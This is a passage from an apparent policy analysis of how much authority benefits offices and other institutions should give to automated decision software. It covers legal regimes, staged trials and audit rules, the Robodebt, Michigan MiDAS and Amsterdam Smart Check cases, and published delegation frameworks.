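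The rules apply only if the technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. A business can avoid them by having a person who understands the output, considers other relevant information and has the authority to change the result. This requires more than a signature, but consumers lose their rights whenever a competent reviewer is present, even one who nearly always agrees with the software. SB 947, the state's new law on discipline and dismissal, instead requires a person's judgement.

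Colorado's AI Act of 2024 came closest to the European model. As passed, it required developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination in decisions about jobs, loans, housing and essential services. It also required users to carry out impact assessments. In 2025 legislators delayed its start from February to 30 June 2026. In 2026 the state moved to replace it with a narrower law focused on notice, explanation and human review, so guides to the 2024 text are no longer reliable for planning.

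### Who decides how risky a system is

| | Influence needed for the rules to apply | Who assigns the tier | Can the tier rule out a decision by software alone? | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | Assists or replaces an official's judgement | The department, through its answers | Yes, at Levels III and IV | Outside experts from Level II, senior officials, and the Treasury Board at Level IV |
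| EU AI Act | Materially influences the outcome, or profiles people | Legislators, but the provider may claim an exemption | Only for uses banned by Article 5 | Usually the provider first, then regulators |
| US federal agencies | Is a principal basis for the decision | OMB's presumptions, which the agency may rebut | No, but the agency must stop a system that doesn't comply and has no waiver | The agency, which reports to OMB |
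| California businesses | Replaces or substantially replaces a person | The regulations | No, though some consumers may opt out | The business, then the state's privacy regulator |

The Canadian and European schemes would cover a decision by an officer who considers a score along with a phone call and a payslip. The American federal scheme might not, if the agency could argue that the score was one factor among several. California's rules on automated decisions would not cover a lender whose loan officer was equally careful. The wider definitions fit the evidence on human review better, since people often follow a score they are free to reject.

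A list is harder to manipulate than a questionnaire. A benefits manager in the EU can't remove a suspension model from Annex III by changing an answer about public scrutiny. But a list puts a model that delays payments by a day in the same category as one that ends them permanently, and legislators have to amend it when someone invents a harmful use they didn't foresee. Canada's questionnaire can assign those two models different levels and can be applied to a new use immediately. It would be more trustworthy if someone outside the department checked the answers before the level took effect.

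Of the four, only Canada requires a human decision solely because a system's general level of impact is high. This requirement comes closest to the non-delegable core, although a points total is a strange way to identify the decisions that belong in it.

### Harm without a test of whether the system works

Suppose two offices each let a model suspend 1,000 claims a month, and 10% of all their claims are overpaid. The first office's model finds 300 overpayments and wrongly stops payments to 700 people. The second office's model does no better than picking claims at random, so it finds 100 and wrongly stops 900. The decision is equally serious in both offices, and the managers could honestly give the same answers about its reversibility, duration and effect on claimants. Both models could end up in the same tier with the same safeguards, although the second is no use for finding overpayments.

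The four schemes do cover performance, some more seriously than others. Canada's questionnaire asks how effective the system is likely to be. In the later Employment Insurance assessment, the answer was "very effective", which added no risk points. Canada also requires testing, separately from the questionnaire. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy and providers to state that level. M-25-21 requires agencies to support the expected benefit with metrics or other analysis. In California, employers can decline to offer an opt-out from some hiring tools only if the tool works for its purpose and doesn't unlawfully discriminate.

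Before any results exist, an institution has to decide how much scrutiny a system needs. Tiers based on possible harm are a reasonable guide at that stage, because a useless appointment reminder wastes a little money, while a useless suspension model can cause people to lose their homes. But a Canadian department repeats the assessment just before launch, when it should have test results. It could then have to show that the system does better than both the existing process and a very simple rule, and be refused permission if it does not. More serious decisions would require stronger evidence.

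The Employment Insurance model shows why the simple rule matters. The earlier assessment listed the model's accuracy at identifying claims with no change as 90%, and the chance that a recalculation would change anything as around 10%. If the first figure means that 90% of the claims the model labelled "no change" had none, the department could have matched that accuracy by labelling every claim "no change".

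## Testing, extending and withdrawing authority

A department can find out whether its model is any better than a one-line rule before the model affects anybody. To do this, it has to start the model with no authority and grant it authority only when measurements support doing so.

### Four stages

In a *silent run*, the software scores every claim, but officers work as before and never see the scores. The office then shows officers the scores as advice, later lets the software settle easy cases alone, and finally widens the range of cases that count as easy. For the benefits office, the plan might look like this:

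| Stage | What the software does | What the office measures | What stops the process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent run | Scores claims that officers handle as before | Overpayments among the software's top 1,000 claims and the officers' 1,000; wrong flags in each group of claimants | The software finds no more than officers or a simple rule do, or its wrong flags fall too heavily on one group |
| Advice | Shows officers its scores on a random half of claims | Officers' mistakes with and without the scores | Officers make as many mistakes with the scores as without them |
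| Easy cases | Pays low-scoring claims alone | Overpayments in a random audit of those claims | The audit passes a limit set in advance |
| Wider scope | Pays claims with higher scores, or of a new type | The same, counted separately for the new claims | The new claims pass the limit |

During a silent run, the office also has to review some of the claims that the software would have chosen but officers did not, without letting the results affect anyone's payments. Officers normally review only the claims they choose, so the office would otherwise have no outcomes for many of the software's choices (the selective labels problem). A silent run also can't show how officers will react to a score, so the advice stage needs its own test.

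The office should measure the overpayment rate for new types of claim separately, because combining them with older types can hide a bad result. Suppose the software already pays 8,500 claims a month, of which 2% are overpaid, and the managers add 500 claims of a new type, of which 20% are overpaid. The overall rate rises only from 2% to 3%.

In this plan, the software never suspends anyone, however well it performs. A year of accurate payments is evidence of how well it pays low-scoring claims, but little evidence about the harm of stopping someone's rent money.

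### How many audits a stopping rule needs

Suppose the managers will let the software pay low-scoring claims as long as no more than 5% of them are overpaid, and audit 200 of those claims at random each month. If the true rate is exactly 5%, they would find 10 overpaid claims on average, but 11 or more in about 42% of months by chance. A better rule is to withdraw the software's authority if an audit finds 16 or more. A system exactly at the limit would then set off a false alarm in about 4% of months, and if the true rate doubled to 10%, the managers would catch it in the first month about 86% of the time.

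With 50 audits a month, stopping at six overpaid claims gives a similar rate of false alarms but catches the doubling in only 38% of months. Managers may therefore take false reassurance from a small audit.

Even the better rule has about a 40% chance of at least one false alarm in a year when a system is operating at the limit. That is tolerable if stopping means officers take the claims back for a month while somebody investigates, but much harder to accept if it means cancelling the project. An office that makes pausing easy can therefore use a stricter rule. Managers should write down the limit, and who will enforce it, before they see any results, because people find reasons to discount a bad month once a system is saving money.

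### Robodebt

Australia's welfare department had a working manual process before it built Robodebt. The department compared the income recipients declared with what their employers told the tax office, and each year officers reviewed about 20,000 files, choosing those with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. An officer read the file, contacted the recipient and, if necessary, asked the employer for details. The department replaced this manual review with a largely automated process for 866,857 discrepancies from three financial years, and later added more years, according to the overview of the Royal Commission's report, reproduced in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023).

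The new system asked recipients to explain the discrepancy online. If they did not reply, could not explain it or confirmed the employer's figure, the system divided that amount evenly among the fortnights in the period the employer had stated, often the whole year. It then raised a debt for any fortnight in which the average was too high for the benefit paid. But the law based entitlement on what a person actually earned in each fortnight.

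Suppose a student earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then stops work and claims a benefit for the other 13 fortnights. Her employer reports A$13,000 for the year, an average of A$500 a fortnight. If the benefit fell by 50 cents for every dollar of fortnightly income above A$100 (an invented rate), she would seem to have been overpaid by A$200 in each of the 13 fortnights. The department would demand A$2,600, although she owed nothing, and could add a 10% penalty. Students were especially exposed to this error because the academic and tax years don't coincide, according to The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*.

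To avoid the debt, recipients had to prove what they had earned up to five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. The department left its compliance team's phone number out of the letters to push people online. In the Dutch childcare benefits affair, parents also had to prove their entitlement, although the authorities should have had to prove fraud.

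The department's 2015 pilots gave it a clear reason to stop. Only about 40% of people made contact, so most of the others could expect a debt based on averaging, whether or not they had received the letter. Nobody properly evaluated the pilots. In September 2016 the department went from a limited release, covering around 1,000 people, to sending 20,000 letters a week. By late January 2017, it had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the online system.

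Warnings came from inside and outside the government, both before the scheme began and while it was running:

| When | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | Government lawyers doubted that averaging was consistent with the law | The proposal to Cabinet left out averaging and said that no new law was needed |
| December 2016 | The media and the Australian Council of Social Service described wrong debts | Ministers defended the scheme |
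| While the scheme ran | Tribunal members set aside debts that rested on averaging alone | The department corrected those cases and went on averaging |
| August 2018 | Outside solicitors advised in a draft that averaging was not permissible | Nobody finalised the draft or acted on it |
| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General advised that averaged income could not prove a debt without other evidence | The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November |

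An outside check made matters worse in April 2017, when the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, reported that the system's rules reflected the law. Ministers then cited the report as proof that the scheme was legal. The tribunal did not publish its rulings at that level, so recipients could not easily find out that someone else had already won on the same point.

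The scheme ran for about four years. The government repaid A$746 million to some 381,000 people and wrote off debts totalling A$1.751 billion. *Accountability and justice* puts the number of people with illegitimate debts at about 433,000. Some people had probably been overpaid, but there is no meaningful error rate, because averaging couldn't establish who owed money and the government cancelled the debts without working out what each person actually owed.

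The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) recommends that people affected by automated decisions have a clear way to seek review, that independent experts be able to examine the rules and algorithms, and that a public body have the power to audit such systems. It also recommends publishing important first-level rulings on social security and giving front-line staff a better way to report problems. Services Australia, which succeeded the department that ran the scheme, says the government has accepted the recommendations, at least in principle.

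### Michigan's fraud findings

The US state of Michigan also averaged wages, and used the result to accuse people of fraud. The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) decided whether people qualified for unemployment benefits and whether they had obtained them dishonestly. Bridge Michigan reports that the system was designed to operate without human oversight.

Between October 2013 and August 2015, the system flagged 53,633 cases as fraud. The state later reviewed 22,427 of them and found no fraud in 20,965, or 93%, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017).

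That figure may not hold for every case. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) describes another review, in which staff had examined 14,454 of 28,000 cases and reversed 6,872, or 47.5%. In 72% of the reversals, the agency had averaged wages over a whole quarter. A woman who earned $6,500 in the first half of a quarter and then lost her job would appear to have earned $500 in each of the 13 weeks. If she truthfully reported no wages in the second half, the agency could treat her as a liar. The case against the system does not depend on the higher figure, because an agency that gets nearly half its fraud findings wrong should not make them automatically.

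In February 2016, state auditors reported that only 8% of appealed fraud findings had been upheld, according to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). Innocent people may be more likely to appeal, so this figure does not measure the error rate for everyone accused. But the agency could have tracked it while the system was running and stopped using the system when it kept losing appeals. In April, the auditors reported that in 2014 the agency had not properly notified the people it accused, so they could not appeal in time. A low number of appeals would therefore not have shown that the findings were accurate.

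### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam's experiment was far smaller, and the city tested its model much more carefully. Caseworkers there screen new welfare applications and send suspicious ones to investigators, who can ask for bank statements or visit the applicant's home. The city built a model, Smart Check, to do the initial screening, hoping to investigate fewer people while finding more applications with real problems.

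Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes a model that scored welfare applications using 15 facts about the applicant, such as assets and earlier benefits, but not gender, nationality or age. The model was an *explainable boosting machine*, which shows how much each fact adds to the score. Applications scoring above 0.56 went to investigators.

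The city first ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators re-examined the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The city measured fairness by the share of each group that the model wrongly flagged. People without Dutch citizenship were 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged than citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one. The city also tested its caseworkers, which few institutions do, and found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

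Engineers then reweighted the training data. Among applications with real problems, they gave more weight to those from people with Western nationalities and less to those from people with non-Western nationalities. They did the reverse among applications without problems. The difference between the two groups almost disappeared, but the correction widened the gap between full-time parents and other applicants, which the city had not tried to fix.

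In 2023 the city tried the corrected model on nearly 1,600 live applications. The bias reappeared in the opposite direction. Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch nationals were more likely to be wrongly flagged than others. The model also led to more investigations and was barely better than the old process at choosing whom to investigate. Lighthouse Reports thinks the threshold was probably too low. More than half of the training cases had been worth investigating, while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people on benefits. A higher threshold could have reduced investigations, but would not obviously have removed the bias.

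In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, stopped the project. He later told the council he would have found it hard to justify a biased algorithm, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The pilot's manager, Paul de Koning, and others had wanted about 12 more months of testing.

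They had a statistical point, since the gap could have been due to chance. Suppose half the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 98 women and 80 men. Women would have been wrongly flagged about 22% more often, but chance would produce a gap at least that large about 15% of the time even if the model treated both groups alike. But the model had also failed to reduce investigations, and each further month would have exposed applicants to unnecessary ones. A second silent run, using the corrected model on new applications, might have revealed the reversed bias without affecting any applicants.

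Accounts also differ on what the pilot compared. The Pulitzer Center reports that a person reviewed each application alongside the model, while Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced the caseworkers' check. If so, the city could no longer compare the two during the pilot, when it most needed to.

The project cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte. In March 2022, a council of benefit recipients and advocates had called for the city to drop it, arguing that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent and that the experiment was disproportionate. They were right that it would fail, but the city found out after only 1,600 applications, less than a tenth of the number of letters Robodebt sent in a single week.

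### Changing authority as evidence arrives

A staged trial reconsiders authority at a few fixed points. Dixon (2026), in *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, proposes adjusting it at every decision. The method combines the software's recommendation with that of an independently validated *reference process*:

action = *α* · (software's recommendation) + (1 − *α*) · (reference recommendation).

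The weight *α* sets how much authority the software has. At 0 the organisation follows the reference process, and at 1 it follows the software. Dixon applies this to investment, where a fund can easily follow the software's suggestions with 30% of its money.

To choose *α*, the organisation keeps a running estimate of conditions it can't observe directly. For the benefits office, there might be two: claimants still resemble those in the training data, or they have changed. Let *b*(*i*) be the probability of condition *i*. Each month the office first allows for the chance that conditions have switched since last month, which gives a new starting probability Π(*i*). It then updates this with the new evidence *q*(*i*) by Bayes' rule:

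*b*(*i*) = *q*(*i*) · Π(*i*) / Σ over *j* of *q*(*j*) · Π(*j*).

Suppose the office was 90% sure last month that claimants had not changed, and there is a 5% chance each month of a switch in either direction. This month's starting probability that they have not changed is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05, or 0.86. If the new evidence favours "changed" by 0.7 to 0.3, that probability falls to about 0.72.

Dixon turns this estimate into a measure called *Belief-at-Risk*:

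BaR = *H* · (1 + *D*) · *C*.

*H* is the office's uncertainty, from 0 to 1, *D* is how far its beliefs have just moved, and *C* is the expected loss under those beliefs. In this example, BaR rises from 0.05 to 0.26 if beliefs had been steady before and the loss is 1 when claimants have changed and 0 otherwise. The policy chooses *α* from a short list to get the best long-run result after several penalties, one of which is proportional to *α* · BaR. A more cautious office can increase this penalty. Authority therefore tends to fall when the office becomes unsure or its beliefs shift suddenly, and to recover as evidence improves.

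Dixon proves that the software cannot gain authority by reporting more confidence if everything else stays the same. This is useful, but the software also supplies the evidence *q*, so bad evidence can still distort the policy's decisions unless records of past performance reveal it.

The main tests used simulated markets, with 500 runs for each kind of software. The average annual growth was:

| Software | Reference process alone | Software alone | Dixon's policy |
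|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 2.0% | −0.4% | 1.3% |
| Fragile, then failing | 5.3% | −2.5% | 5.6% |
| Improving | 4.1% | 7.5% | 5.0% |
| Perfect | 4.7% | 8.9% | 6.1% |

Like insurance, the policy avoids most of the damage from bad software but gives up much of the gain from good software. Dixon compared it with five simpler rules, such as a fixed weight or a confidence threshold. The policy scored best for three of four kinds of software, but a rule that pulled strongly towards the reference process did better when the software was always poor. However, the score measured much the same things that the policy was built to maximise. On risk-adjusted investment returns, the policy only tied with the confidence threshold in average rank.

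When Dixon improved the evidence in a replay of real market data, the software's authority rose from 0.26 to 0.76, as intended. But the Sharpe ratio, which measures return relative to risk, fell from 1.54 to −0.08. Dixon was testing whether authority responds to evidence, not looking for a profitable strategy, but an institution would also want its decisions to get better.

### When the feedback is wrong

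A benefits office may never learn that it suspended an honest claimant if she doesn't ask for a review, whereas an investor soon learns whether a price rose. If 700 of 1,000 suspensions are wrong but only 70 claimants successfully challenge theirs, an office that counts every unchallenged suspension as correct will record an error rate of 7% instead of 70%. An adaptive policy using those records would give the software more authority. Robodebt had the same flaw, since it treated people's failure to reply as grounds for a debt.

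Dixon's policy also needs a sound process to fall back on, and Amsterdam's manual check was biased. Nor can an office suspend 30% of a claim the way a fund invests 30% of its money, because paying the claimant 70% of her benefit would be a new decision that neither the software nor the officer had recommended.

The office could still borrow the idea by letting *α* be the share of claims the software may settle and using random audits for feedback. A sensible rule would reduce the software's authority automatically after a bad audit, but require a manager's approval for any increase. A mistaken reduction takes up officers' time, while a mistaken increase can harm claimants for months before the next audit reveals it.

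### Why authority is hard to take back

Michigan's unemployment agency stopped automatic fraud findings in August 2015 and assigned them to trained staff. More than eight years later, it was still replacing the software. Dale (2023), the agency's director, described a $78 million contract with Deloitte for a new system that would give the agency easier access to its own data and let it make changes faster. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency (2023) reported that the old system could not handle some kinds of fraud in pandemic-era claims because nobody had programmed it to. An office can withdraw a system's authority without removing the system, but only if the contract lets staff turn off individual functions and get the data out.

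Rebuilding a workforce is harder than changing a system's settings. Robodebt's expected savings depended on keeping officers out of most cases, and when the online system failed, the department had to bring in many people on short-term contracts and through labour-hire firms. To be able to pause its software, the benefits office needs enough experienced officers to take over the claims, so it has to give up some of the savings that justified the software.

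Governments also spend the expected savings before making them. Robodebt was the largest part of a budget package meant to save A$1.7 billion over five years, so a minister who stopped it would have had to explain the shortfall. An office that counts savings only after an audit confirms them gives its managers less reason to ignore bad news.

Undoing past decisions requires records that may no longer exist. Michigan's agency needed weekly wage records to check its averaged figures, and often had difficulty getting them from employers. It finished reviewing its fraud cases only in August 2017, two years after the automatic findings ended, and was then refunding more than $20.8 million (Michigan Talent Investment Agency, *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases*, 2017). Even Amsterdam, which was unusually open, could not reproduce how it had split its data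 between training and testing. For each decision, an office should keep the inputs, score, threshold and model version so that it can later find everyone affected by a fault.

Departments also need to record how they handle legal warnings. The Royal Commission recommended that the social services department finalise draft legal advice within three months, unless officials document a decision not to. Under that rule, an official would have had to give a written reason for ignoring the 2018 advice on averaging.

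Stopping the software can also return people to a process that has faults. Amsterdam went back to caseworkers whom its own tests had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. The city promised a report on human bias in its welfare process, but has postponed it several times. The city could have kept auditing a random sample of the caseworkers' decisions after the pilot ended, using the same measure of wrong flags that had led it to stop the model.

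## Published frameworks applied to one case

The managers in the benefits case might hope for a quicker way to choose the software's role than trials, audits and legal advice. Several published frameworks let a manager or designer make that choice by considering a few features of the decision.

MIT CISR, a research centre at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that works with large companies, published the briefing *Designing Decision Rights for AI* in 2026. The briefing's AI Decision Matrix sorts business decisions by ambiguity and risk. Lubars and Tan (2019), in *Ask not what AI can do, but what AI should do*, try to explain which tasks people are willing to hand over to AI. Gonzalez, Donahue and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making*, look for *complementarity*, where people and AI together do better than either alone. Feng, McDonald and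 Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, classify AI agents (programs that carry out tasks using other software) by the role they leave to the user.

| | What goes in | What comes out | Evidence | Say for the people decided about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT CISR | How clearly data settle the decision, and what an error costs the company | Automate, manage, enable or lead | 30 interviews with 27 executives at nine companies | None |
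| Lubars and Tan | Motivation, difficulty, risk and trust | One of four degrees, from no AI to full automation | 992 survey responses about 100 tasks | None, unless they happen to be the ones delegating the task |
| Gonzalez and colleagues | Strengths and weaknesses of people and AI in reasoning, memory and attention, and rules for coordinating them | A division of roles | Earlier research, much of it from laboratories | A brief mention of ways to seek redress |
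| Feng and colleagues | How much the designer wants the user involved | A level from 1 to 5 | An argument with one worked example | None, because the "user" is whoever makes the request |

Nobody designed these frameworks for a benefits office, and Feng and colleagues say they are describing agents rather than prescribing how to build them. But a manager with a new model and a deadline may well use one anyway.

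### Whose losses count as risk

The matrix sorts decisions into four types. Companies should automate *routine* decisions, which are clear and low-stakes. For *consequential* decisions, which are clear but high-stakes, they should manage the system by setting limits and having people handle exceptions. *Exploratory* decisions are ambiguous but low-stakes, so people can experiment with AI. *Strategic* decisions are ambiguous and high-stakes, and people should lead them.

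MIT CISR gives the example of One NZ, a New Zealand telecommunications company with more than 50 AI agents. Its leaders decided that the company must never get a customer's price wrong, and used that rule to choose which conversations needed a person. Every agent also has a named owner who answers for its results, an arrangement a benefits office could usefully copy.

The matrix's definition of risk is a problem here because it covers financial, operational and reputational damage to the organisation, not harm to the claimant. Suppose a wrongful suspension costs the benefits office £100 in paperwork, while an overpayment costs it £1,000. Suspending someone's benefits would then count as the lower-risk decision. Under the matrix, the office would automate suspensions wherever the records are clear, and have people supervise payments more closely. Where the records are unclear, a suspension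 would count as an exploratory decision, the same category as drafting a marketing campaign at One NZ.

A manager who expected a scandal could count it as reputational damage, but Robodebt ran for about four years before the government had to repay the money, so counting the claimant's loss is more reliable. That makes suspension high-risk, so people would manage the clear cases and lead the rest. This change is compatible with the matrix, since the briefing recommends that companies be explicit about who bears the consequences, but the matrix doesn't require it.

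### Whose preferences count

Lubars and Tan asked Americans on an online work platform to rate one task each and say how much of it they would give to AI. On a scale from 1 (no AI) to 4 (full automation), none of the 100 tasks averaged 3.5 or more. Most people wanted a person to lead with help from AI. Trust in the AI's ability correlated most strongly with willingness to delegate, at 0.59 for tasks done by an expert. Risk had no statistically reliable correlation with willingness to delegate once the researchers corrected for the number of tests.

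The survey had no question about benefits. The closest tasks were hiring, which scored 2.2 when an expert did it, and judging a defendant's risk of reoffending, which scored 1.8. Each average comes from about five people, so the difference would disappear if two of them changed their answers by one step.

*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) reports a more recent survey of 289 American adults who had used AI. They gave 2,601 ratings of 45 tasks, and wanted AI to do the entire task in 15% of ratings and none of it in 16%. They were most keen to delegate travel and communication, and least keen to delegate mental health and emotional support. Trust was again strongly associated with delegation. Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people often want AI to do much of the work while they keep the final say, although only 8.8% of the written answers explicitly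 asked for review, approval or control.

All 45 tasks concerned the respondents' own affairs, and someone who lets AI book her flight has not agreed to let an agency use it to stop her rent money.

In three studies for *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants*, Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025) asked 3,249 people in the United States and Britain, including benefit claimants, whether they would prefer an official or an AI to decide benefit claims. The AI was described as faster than officials but more likely to refuse people wrongly. On a scale from 0 (definitely an official) to 100 (definitely the AI), American claimants were on average 5.9 points less willing than non-claimants to let AI decide. The gap was 5.7 points in Britain, where half the respondents claimed Universal Credit.

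A representative survey would largely hide the gap between claimants' and non-claimants' views. If claimants make up a fifth of the sample, the overall average is only 1.2 points from the non-claimant average but 4.7 points from the claimant average. Non-claimants also can't reliably guess what claimants want. In Britain, they overestimated claimants' willingness by 4.2 points even when Dong and colleagues paid them for accurate guesses. Telling people they could challenge a refusal made no significant difference to their preferences, so the office can't assume that adding an appeal will win claimants over.

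Preferences alone can't settle how to divide authority between officials and the AI. British respondents slightly preferred officials even when the AI was equally fast and accurate, and an office that always followed this preference might keep a process that wrongs more claimants. But claimants know how a delay or a wrongful refusal affects them, so the office should consult them when it chooses the objective and the safeguards.

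### Who signs

Gonzalez and colleagues want people to set the goals and approve consequential decisions, because software can't bear responsibility. In their loan approval example, AI scores the applications, while officers decide borderline cases and communicate the results. This principle and the example conflict when a benefits claim has a 98% chance of overpayment. The claim isn't borderline, so under the loan example the software would decide whether to suspend it, but suspension is consequential, so under the principle an officer should approve it.

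Their paper recommends training, rules for handling disagreement, and reviews after mistakes, but it doesn't specify how good the officers must be for their signature to be useful. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) points out a related difficulty: nobody can directly measure complementarity while a decision is being made. The office could find out whether last year's officers improved on the model, but that wouldn't tell it whether to believe the officer or the model about a claim being decided today.

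*Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* asks why, apart from ethical and legal reasons, a person should be involved when the AI is more accurate. For suspensions, the ethical and legal reasons are strong, and the managers should state them openly.

Feng and colleagues give more weight to what the person does, and they define five levels. At Level 1 the user is an operator, who runs the work and asks the agent for help. The user is a collaborator at Level 2 and a consultant at Level 3. At Level 4 the user only approves important actions or clears obstacles, and at Level 5 the user watches and can intervene only with an emergency off-switch. Feng and colleagues think Level 1 suits high-stakes expert work, while Level 4 suits large numbers of lower-stakes decisions. An officer who clicks "approve" under the word "suspend" is at Level 4. She could meet the signature requirement in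 Gonzalez and colleagues' framework even though Feng and colleagues recommend her role for less serious decisions.

The levels have become a popular way to describe products. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) drew on them to select and document 30 widely used agents. Trumpler and colleagues object that such schemes are coarse and depend on personal judgement.

Feng and colleagues also propose *autonomy certificates*, in which an outside body sets the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. The developer would have to renew the certificate after changing the agent's tools or surroundings. A model certified to pick claims for review would therefore need a new certificate before anyone connected it to the payment system, a small configuration change that turns reviews into suspensions.

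Levels of autonomy don't measure how an action can affect people, so Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, add a second scale, from reasoning about supplied text up to actions that are hard to undo. They argue that software with more power to act should have less independence. But their top level includes payments as well as changes to official records. Applied strictly, their rule would require an officer to release each of the 10,000 monthly payments, though officers can review only a tenth that many claims. Money is hard to recover once sent, but a claimant usually suffers more when it doesn't arrive.

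The frameworks therefore give the office different answers:

| | Paying low-scoring claims | Selecting claims for review | Suspending claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT CISR, counting the office's losses | Manage | Automate | Automate if the records are clear |
| MIT CISR, counting claimants' losses | Automate | Automate | Manage clear cases, lead the rest |
| Lubars and Tan | No similar task | A person leads, judging by the reoffending task | A person leads, judging by the same task |
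| Gonzalez and colleagues | Software handles clear cases | Software ranks the claims | An officer signs |
| Feng and colleagues | Level 4 or 5 | Level 4 or 5 | Level 1 |
| Safin and Balta | An officer controls each payment | Software, with little supervision | An officer controls each suspension |

### Nine questions in order

None of these frameworks covers everything the office needs to know. The following sequence combines the evidence and arguments about each question. No published framework sets it out in this form, and nobody has tested it as a whole.

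1. Who may authorise the software to use this power, and who will answer for it?
2. Is the decision reserved for a person, either by law or because a mistake could do serious harm that nobody can undo?
3. Does the objective measure what the institution should care about, including the harm its own action can do?
4. Does the software do better than the present process and a very simple rule?
5. Which cases should the software settle, and which should go to a person?
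6. Do the people who review those cases have the time, information and freedom to change the result, and do they correct mistakes?
7. What happens to somebody who meets this system, or others like it, many times?
8. Which laws apply to the arrangement as designed?
9. What evidence will end the software's authority, who will act on it, and who will take over the work?

The office should go through the list separately for each power. It can settle who is responsible and whether the decision is reserved before it spends money on a trial. It has to choose the objective before it tests accuracy, because the test only measures how well the model predicts that objective. Dividing the cases requires an estimate of how often officers are wrong, so the office must redo the division once it has measured that rate.

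The check for reserved decisions includes outright legal bans because a ban should stop the project early. The rest of the legal review has to wait until the office has a design, because many legal duties depend on details such as whether a person is meaningfully involved.

### Paying

Legislation determines who is entitled to the benefit, and a named manager can publish the score below which the office pays without a check. The argument for reserving decisions for humans does not require an officer to approve a payment.

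The test of accuracy should compare the software with other ways of choosing which 9,000 claims to pay unread, since officers can read only 1,000 of the 10,000. Suppose 1,000 claims are overpaid and 300 of these are among the model's 1,000 highest scores. If officers read those 1,000 and the office pays the rest, 700 overpayments get through. If the office picked the 9,000 at random, about 900 would get through.

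In this example, 7.8% of the claims paid without review are overpaid, and the managers should allow for this when they set their audit limit. A rule to stop the software whenever an audit of 200 claims found 16 or more overpayments would stop it in about half of all months, even though the model was still better than chance.

The software may therefore pay the claims it doesn't select, as long as random samples are audited and, in the EU, a law authorises automatic decisions. If the software fails, the office can keep paying claims and randomly select which ones to review, so claimants don't have to wait for a repair.

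### Selecting for review

The software may also choose claims for review, provided that payment continues during the review. An unnecessary review is a nuisance, but the office can keep it short and the claimant still receives her money. *AllotNet* (2026), a paper on allocating humanitarian aid, makes the same distinction. Its system may build a queue for people to review but "may not reject anyone on its own".

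Recorded overpayments are a weak objective because they reflect where earlier officers looked. The office can improve them by giving 200 of its 1,000 reviews to randomly chosen claims and training later models on the results, adjusting for the claims' different chances of selection. If officers get these claims in the same queue as the others, without a label or a score, they can't treat a claim's presence there as proof that something is wrong with it.

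One danger is that the model selects the same person repeatedly, which a monthly accuracy figure doesn't measure. Suppose the same people claim every month, and one of them has a high score because her self-employed earnings are irregular. The model could select her 12 times a year, while random selection would select her about once. The office could exempt her from selection by the model for six months after a review finds her claim correct, unless her circumstances change.

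### Suspending

The software should not suspend anyone. The possible harm is serious and hard to undo, so a person should make the decision. The model also fails the test of a valid objective. The cost thresholds would have let software suspend the highest-scoring claims, but they were based on an invented price.

An officer may suspend a claim after reading the records and giving the claimant a chance to reply. She should record her own judgement before she sees the score, and name the evidence that supports suspension. "Suspend" shouldn't be the default option on the screen. These conditions make her role closer to that of the operator than the approver in Feng and colleagues' framework.

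Pausing payment during a review is also a suspension, even if the office calls it a check. A claimant who can't pay the rent on Friday gains little from an officer's approval the following Wednesday.

### Facts that would change the result

| Change in the facts | New result |
|---|---|
| A one-line rule finds as many overpayments as the model | The office uses the rule to select claims |
| Officers miss most planted mistakes even without seeing the score | They lose the power to suspend until they improve |
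| The office starts adding penalties to overpayments it finds later | Software pays fewer claims unread, or the office waives penalties on claims it chose not to check |
| The payment is a small bonus that nobody relies on, and the office can restore it within two days | Software may hold it briefly, if a trial finds little harm |
| Two other agencies buy the same model | The agencies agree a limit on how often they review one person |

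A more accurate model would give officers a better list of claims and fewer honest claimants to bother, but it would not by itself give the software the power to suspend.

*AllotNet* notes that the EU AI Act's entry on public assistance covers a charity's own system only if the charity acts on behalf of a public authority. A change in who runs the scheme can therefore change how the law applies, even though the harm to a family that wrongly loses food aid is the same.

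### Whether any general framework can work

A parole officer, a doctor or a benefits adviser might say that nine general questions can't replace knowledge of the field. Lubars and Tan share some of this doubt, writing that it is unclear how to generalise from doctors using AI to diagnose cancer to judges using it to predict reoffending. Even within one field, the best arrangement can depend on where the decision is made. Trumpler and colleagues found that, in a simulated supply chain, greater autonomy helped the companies furthest from the customer and harmed those closest.

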